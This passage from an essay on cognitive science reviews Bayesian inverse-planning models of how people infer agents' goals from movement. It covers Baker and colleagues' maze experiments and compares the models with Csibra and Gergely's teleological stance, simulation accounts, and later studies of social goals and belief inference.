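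People probably don't believe that aliens have a 43 percent chance of changing goals before every step. Such an alien would keep its goal through five chances to switch only about 6 percent of the time. The best β also fell from 2 to 0.5, so people in the hindsight task responded as if the aliens were much noisier. Baker and colleagues suggested that the task may have been harder, or that the instructions may have contributed by saying that scientists were "not sure how the aliens decide where to go". Both explanations are plausible, and both imply that β and γ partly reflect the task, so they don't directly measure how rational or steady people take others to be.

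### When the via-point model wins

The 2009 paper's third experiment expanded the mouse-and-cheese task. Twenty-three people watched eight aliens each travel to a visible goal four times. After each run, they judged whether the alien would next take a direct path or one through a particular unmarked square. The researchers varied whether the alien took direct paths, whether there was a wall, and whether the unmarked square was near the goal or far from it.

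When the alien made needless detours through the square, people expected the indirect path more strongly with each run. Longer detours had a greater effect than short ones. When the alien passed through the square only because a wall made that the efficient route, people expected it to go directly. They expected this even more strongly when the earlier runs shared no square where the alien might have been stopping.

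This time the via-point model performed best by far, with a cross-validated correlation of 0.96. The changing-goal and memoryless models both reached 0.54, and the fixed-goal model scored −0.03 because it always predicted the direct path. Baker explains that the changing-goal model could learn that the alien pursued the square half the time and the goal half the time, but not that the square came first.

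Only one of the models could represent a regular stop on the way, so it is not surprising that it fitted best once people had noticed the habit. It is more impressive that it closely matched how quickly they became convinced, over eight different sets of runs. The experiment provides little evidence about people's expectations of how common such stops are, because the model fitted well with κ anywhere from 0.05 to 0.95, provided β was not too low.

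No single model thus accounts for all three experiments. Baker and colleagues proposed that people also infer which kind of goal someone has, an idea they had already raised in 2007. An observer who sees many sudden turns would come to expect changing goals, and one who sees repeated detours through the same place would come to expect via-points. This inference applies Bayes' rule to the models themselves, using the probability of all the movements in an experiment under each model, averaged over the possible goals and settings.

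In each experiment, the model that gave the movements the highest probability also best predicted people's judgments. In the first experiment, the logarithm of this probability was −641.9 for the changing-goal model and −651.6 for the via-point model, where a number closer to zero means a higher probability. In the third, the via-point model did better, with −236.5 against −294.3.

This shows that switching between models would be reasonable, but not that people do it, because the calculation uses only the aliens' movements, not the participants' ratings. The three matches are also not all independent, because the first two experiments used the same set of paths. The third experiment changed both the displays and the question, from what the alien wanted to where it would go next, and the new question might itself have led people to think about goals differently. A direct test would show one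 group many sudden turns and another group many detours through the same square, then ask both about the same ambiguous path.

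## Is inverse planning still the teleological stance?

Every model in the maze experiments predicts an agent's actions from its goal and the layout of the room, without separately representing what the agent believes. The teleological stance also leaves beliefs out, and in 2009 Baker and colleagues presented their model as a formal version of it. They drew one diagram in which beliefs and desires lead to an action, and another in which the environment and the goal do. They wrote that they were formalising the second, which they credited to the infant researchers.

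In the 2007 paper, Baker and colleagues did not claim that inverse planning is the teleological stance. They cited the jumping-circle study alongside Dennett as a source for the principle of rationality, but the word "teleological" appears only in the title of a work they cite. Their 2005 paper is closer to Dennett's intentional stance. They began with that stance and wrote that their variables for the environment, the goal and the action correspond to beliefs, desires and actions.

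The core mathematics hardly changed between 2005 and 2009. In all three papers, the probability of an action depends on how much effort it would take to reach the goal through the actual maze. The model is the infant account if the maze in the equations represents the world, and a simple version of the adult account if it represents what the agent believes about the world. Both interpretations produce the same results as long as the agent knows the whole maze.

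The infant researchers Csibra and Gergely welcomed the model. In *‘Obsessed with goals’* (2007), they cited the 2005 paper as evidence that assuming efficiency is a "computationally viable" way to understand actions. They also compared the task to vision, as Baker's group had. Someone who pours water from a bottle into a cup may want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup or measure the water, and an observer cannot tell which from the pouring alone.

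### From a verdict to a probability

In 1998, Csibra and Gergely wrote that a goal explains an action "if, and only if" the action is the most justifiable one available. On a strict reading, a single wasted step rules a goal out, whereas in Baker's model it only makes the goal less likely. The model approaches the strict test as β rises, because the probability of any inefficient step falls towards zero.

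Even then, the model can rank two goals that both pass the test. Suppose an agent on an open grid takes one diagonal step up and to the right. If its goal lies on that diagonal, no other first step is as good. If the goal is three squares to the right and one up, a step to the right would be just as efficient, because the diagonal step could come later. A perfectly efficient agent with the second goal would start diagonally half the time, so the step favours the first goal by two to one.

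By 2007, Csibra and Gergely were also saying that the more an action looks like the best way to reach a supposed goal, the more likely that goal is to be the real one. Treating goal attribution as a matter of degree therefore refines their stance without changing its basic idea.

Prior expectations are a bigger addition. The efficiency test doesn't consider how common a goal is, so Csibra and Gergely left that to background knowledge. A hammer blow may be an equally efficient way to make sparks and to drive in a nail, but an observer who knows that someone is building a house will infer that the goal is to drive in a nail. The Bayesian model combines this knowledge with efficiency in a single calculation, and either can outweigh the other. The main result of the maze experiments depends on this addition, because the fixed-goal, via-point and changing-goal models all measure efficiency in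 the same way but differ in their prior assumptions about what kinds of goals agents have. The teleological stance alone therefore doesn't predict which of the three would match people best.

### Can a causal model describe a non-causal explanation?

In 2007, Baker and colleagues wrote of a process "by which goals cause behavior". By contrast, Csibra and Gergely described infants' explanations as "neither mentalistic nor causal". In their view, the end state justifies the action but does not cause it.

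The best argument that inverse planning is compatible with the teleological stance is that Bayes' rule requires only the probability of the path given the goal. An observer could treat that probability as a measure of how well the goal justifies the path, without any view on what caused the agent to move. Baker and colleagues also described their framework as a rational analysis, which specifies what a good solution to a problem is and leaves open how the mind reaches it.

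The best argument that inverse planning is no longer the teleological stance comes from the changing-goal model, which did best in both 2007 experiments. When the alien stops heading for A and starts heading for B, the walls have not moved and both places are still there, so nothing outside the alien explains the change. In the model, the change comes from a hidden state of the agent that usually persists but sometimes switches, which is close to what people ordinarily call an intention.

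A defender of the teleological reading could reply that the observer sees two actions in a row, each with its own end state, and that the first was never finished. Csibra and Gergely point out in *Teleological understanding of actions* that infants can find goals for unfinished and failed actions. The reply is coherent, but the observer would still need to know how often agents abandon one end state for another, and the original stance did not include that information.

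The two views differ in how an observer could influence what someone does. Csibra and Gergely noted that with only the teleological stance, a person could influence an action only by changing the physical situation, for example by blocking the way. Someone who treats beliefs and desires as causes can also inform, promise or plead. To distinguish the views, experimenters could ask people what would happen if someone talked the alien out of going to A. In the maze experiments, people only interpreted or predicted movements, so the results fit either view.

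The two groups also understand the absence of beliefs differently. For Baker and colleagues, the model without beliefs is the limiting case of a fuller model when the agent sees everything and its beliefs therefore match the environment. Csibra and Gergely compared adding mental states to extending the real numbers to the complex numbers. People can use real numbers without treating them as complex numbers whose imaginary part is zero, and an observer can likewise ignore beliefs without attributing true ones. In their later chapter, they suggested that even adults usually think about mental states only when they have reason to suspect that these differ from reality. The adults in the maze experiments had little reason to suspect that the aliens were wrong about the walls, so they may have ignored beliefs too.

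### Theory or simulation

Psychologists also disagree about where an observer's expectations come from. On "theory" accounts, people hold a theory of how agents behave, while on "simulation" accounts they imagine themselves in the agent's place and plan as they would themselves. Baker and colleagues argued in 2007 that inverse planning fits both, because Bayes' rule works the same way wherever its inputs come from. Observers could predict actions from a theory of rational behaviour and base their priors on what rational agents tend to want, or they could simulate the agent by predicting actions with their own planner and basing their priors on their own preferences.

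The group initially leaned towards a theory-based account over simulation. In 2009, Baker and colleagues wrote that one of their original motivations was to formalise an intuitive theory of mind, and that one of them had argued against simulation elsewhere. They proposed an experiment that might decide between the two accounts. Researchers would measure how people plan in some setting, build a model from those choices, and test whether inverting the model predicts how the same people interpret others' actions.

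Suppose someone habitually walks close to walls, even when this makes the trip longer. If they understand other people by simulating them, another person's detour along a wall should look normal to them and tell them little about that person's goal. If they rely on a theory that agents are efficient, they should treat the detour as evidence against any goal it leads away from. Testing this requires a task in which people plan differently from one another and from an ideal planner. Simple mazes are probably unsuitable, because nearly everyone would take the shortest route. Even a result in favour of simulation would leave some doubt, because people's theory of others might include the belief that others share their habits.

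Csibra and Gergely likewise thought that simulation and teleological reasoning are hard to tell apart when the agent resembles the observer. Unfamiliar agents provide a better test. If infants expect an arm to bend in a way no real arm could, they are probably not using their own motor system to predict the movement. But Csibra and Gergely also cited evidence that infants more readily see a goal in actions they can perform themselves, which favours simulation. They concluded that people use both methods, along with learned associations between actions and their effects. Simulation is well suited to following a familiar action as it happens, and teleological reasoning is well suited to working out the purpose of an unfamiliar one.

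### What the model starts with

Baker and colleagues gave the model the cost of every move, a complete map, the possible goals and the fact that the moving circle was an agent. In a 2007 laboratory abstract on the same project, they wrote that computers had "great difficulty with goal inference" and that they hoped models of human inference would help close the gap. The maze results were only a first step towards that aim, because a program given this much information can match people's ratings without being able to find the goals in, say, a video of a street.

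Assuming that an observer knows the costs of actions is substantial, since observers rarely know how much effort a movement takes an unfamiliar creature. Csibra and Gergely suggest that infants begin with rough substitutes for effort, such as the length of a path or the number of steps in an action, and refine them as they learn how bodies move. The distance-based costs in the mazes are a similar substitute.

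The maze model also has no measure of how much an agent wants its goal. Costs stop only when the agent reaches the goal, so setting out is always the best plan, however far away the goal is. Liu and colleagues (2017) describe a fuller calculation, the "naïve utility calculus", in which the observer subtracts the cost of an action from its reward. An agent should pursue a goal that is worth 5 and costs 3 to reach, but not one that is worth 1 and costs 2, because the result would be −1. The observer can then use the costs an agent accepts to judge how much it values a goal.

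Baker and colleagues told participants that they were watching intelligent aliens, so participants didn't have to judge whether the movement came from an agent. Infants get no such instructions, and people outside the laboratory must often work this out for themselves. In 2009, Baker and colleagues outlined a two-level model of that judgment. The upper level would compare whether the movement came from an intentional agent, a living thing moving without intention, or an inanimate object. The lower level would find the best specific explanation of each kind, such as a particular goal. Movement would then be evidence of agency whenever a goal explained it better than the alternatives did. They described the model as work in progress and gave no results.

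### Movement for its own sake

A fixed list of destinations is a serious limitation when an agent is not trying to get anywhere. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about ‘irrational’ actions*, showed 128 adults an animated character called Tim, who repeatedly jumped and then slid to one side and back, alternating left and right. For 26 of them, the scene also contained coloured balls and boxes, and the same movements put balls into boxes of the matching colour. All 26 said Tim meant to sort the balls. The other 102 saw him move in an empty space, and 50 of them said his intention was the movement itself, for example to jump and then slide. Thirty-three, including seven who named both kinds of goal, supplied an outside goal, such as reaching something above him.

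These answers reflected how people understood Tim's actions, because they went with different expectations about what he would do next. Of the 43 people who had named a movement goal and no outside goal, 36 gave answers consistent with expecting the left-right pattern to continue. With the balls present, 24 of 26 gave answers consistent with expecting Tim to break the pattern and put the last ball in the correct box. The movement also had to look deliberate. When a machine pushed Tim along the same path while he slept, none of 30 people said the movement was his goal.

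Such cases are awkward for the teleological stance because the action has no further end state to reach efficiently. Schachner and Carey rejected the view, which they attributed to Csibra among others, that people see goals only in actions that efficiently change something in the world. The maze models cannot represent Tim's routine either, since their goals are places. But a Bayesian observer can add routines to the list of possible goals. Schachner and Carey argued that this also explains why people infer that a routine is the goal only when no other goal fits. There are so many possible routines that each must start with a very low probability.

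Suppose an observer divides half the prior probability equally among five ordinary goals and the other half equally among a thousand routines. Each ordinary goal starts at 0.1 and each routine at 0.0005. If sorting balls and performing a certain routine both predict Tim's movements perfectly, sorting is 200 times as likely. Without the balls, any ordinary goal would make some of his steps wasteful. At β = 2, three such steps, each adding one unit to the expected cost, make the path less than 1/400 as probable under that goal as under the routine. The routine is then at least twice as likely as any one ordinary goal.

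Schachner and Carey argued in words, without fitting a model to the answers, and their third experiment supports a graded account less clearly. In it, Tim carried a star towards a box. None of the 30 people who saw only this approach named a movement goal. In four other versions he also moved away, reversing direction one, two, three or four times, and 10, 12, 13 and 10 people out of 30 named a movement goal. Each reversal wastes more effort, so on a graded account the numbers should keep rising. A jump after the first reversal followed by a plateau looks more like the old pass-or-fail test. However, groups of this size could hide a moderate rise, and the longer sequences may also have suggested other outside goals, such as showing off the star.

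Adding routines also makes the theory harder to test, because any movement fits some routine. The theory then makes definite predictions only if researchers know how unlikely people think routines are before seeing the movement, and these experiments did not measure that.

### Other agents and incomplete knowledge

Later models relaxed several of the 2007 assumptions. In *Theory-based Social Goal Inference* (2008), Baker, Goodman and Tenenbaum asked 20 people whether each of two aliens was approaching or avoiding the other. In some displays the aliens made the same movements but the gaps in the walls were in different places, and people's judgments changed with the gaps. A planning model predicted these changes, while a model based on motion cues predicted none. An alien's best plan depended on whether it could anticipate the other's moves, so the researchers compared a version of the planning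 model in which the aliens had beliefs about each other's goals with one in which they had none. The experiment is good evidence that people consider plans, but it does not show that they consider beliefs, because the two versions made similar predictions for these displays.

To model helping and hindering, Ullman and colleagues made one agent's reward depend on another's. A helper gains when the other agent does well and a hinderer gains when it does badly, so an observer has to work out both agents' goals together. Across 96 clips judged by 20 adults, the planning model's predictions correlated with people's judgments at 0.83, compared with 0.77 for a model that used ten visual cues. The lead is modest, but the cue model had considerable help because the researchers fitted its weights directly to people's judgments. They also chose the planning model's parameter ranges to suit the displays.

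In 2011, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum made the change that matters most for the teleological stance by dropping the assumption that agents know everything about their surroundings. In their displays, a hungry student looks for lunch on a campus visited by Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks. There are only two parking spots, and a building may hide one of them. In one display, the student walks past the Korean truck, looks behind the building, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. The best explanation is that the student wanted Mexican food, although the Mexican truck is absent.

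A student who knew where every truck was would have had no reason to look. The 2011 model therefore gives the student degrees of belief about what is behind the building, updates them according to what the student can see, and infers beliefs and desires together. The researchers used an approximation because exact planning under such uncertainty takes too much computation, which was one reason the 2009 paper had left beliefs out. Using ratings from 16 people, they compared the model with a version that still assumed full knowledge, and the model with beliefs did substantially better.

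According to Csibra and Gergely, children add mental states to the teleological stance to explain actions that the real situation does not justify. The student is uncertain, not necessarily mistaken, but the actual positions of the trucks cannot justify the walk, which makes sense only given what the student thought might be there. The observer still judges the walk by its efficiency, but has to do so for the campus as the student imagines it.
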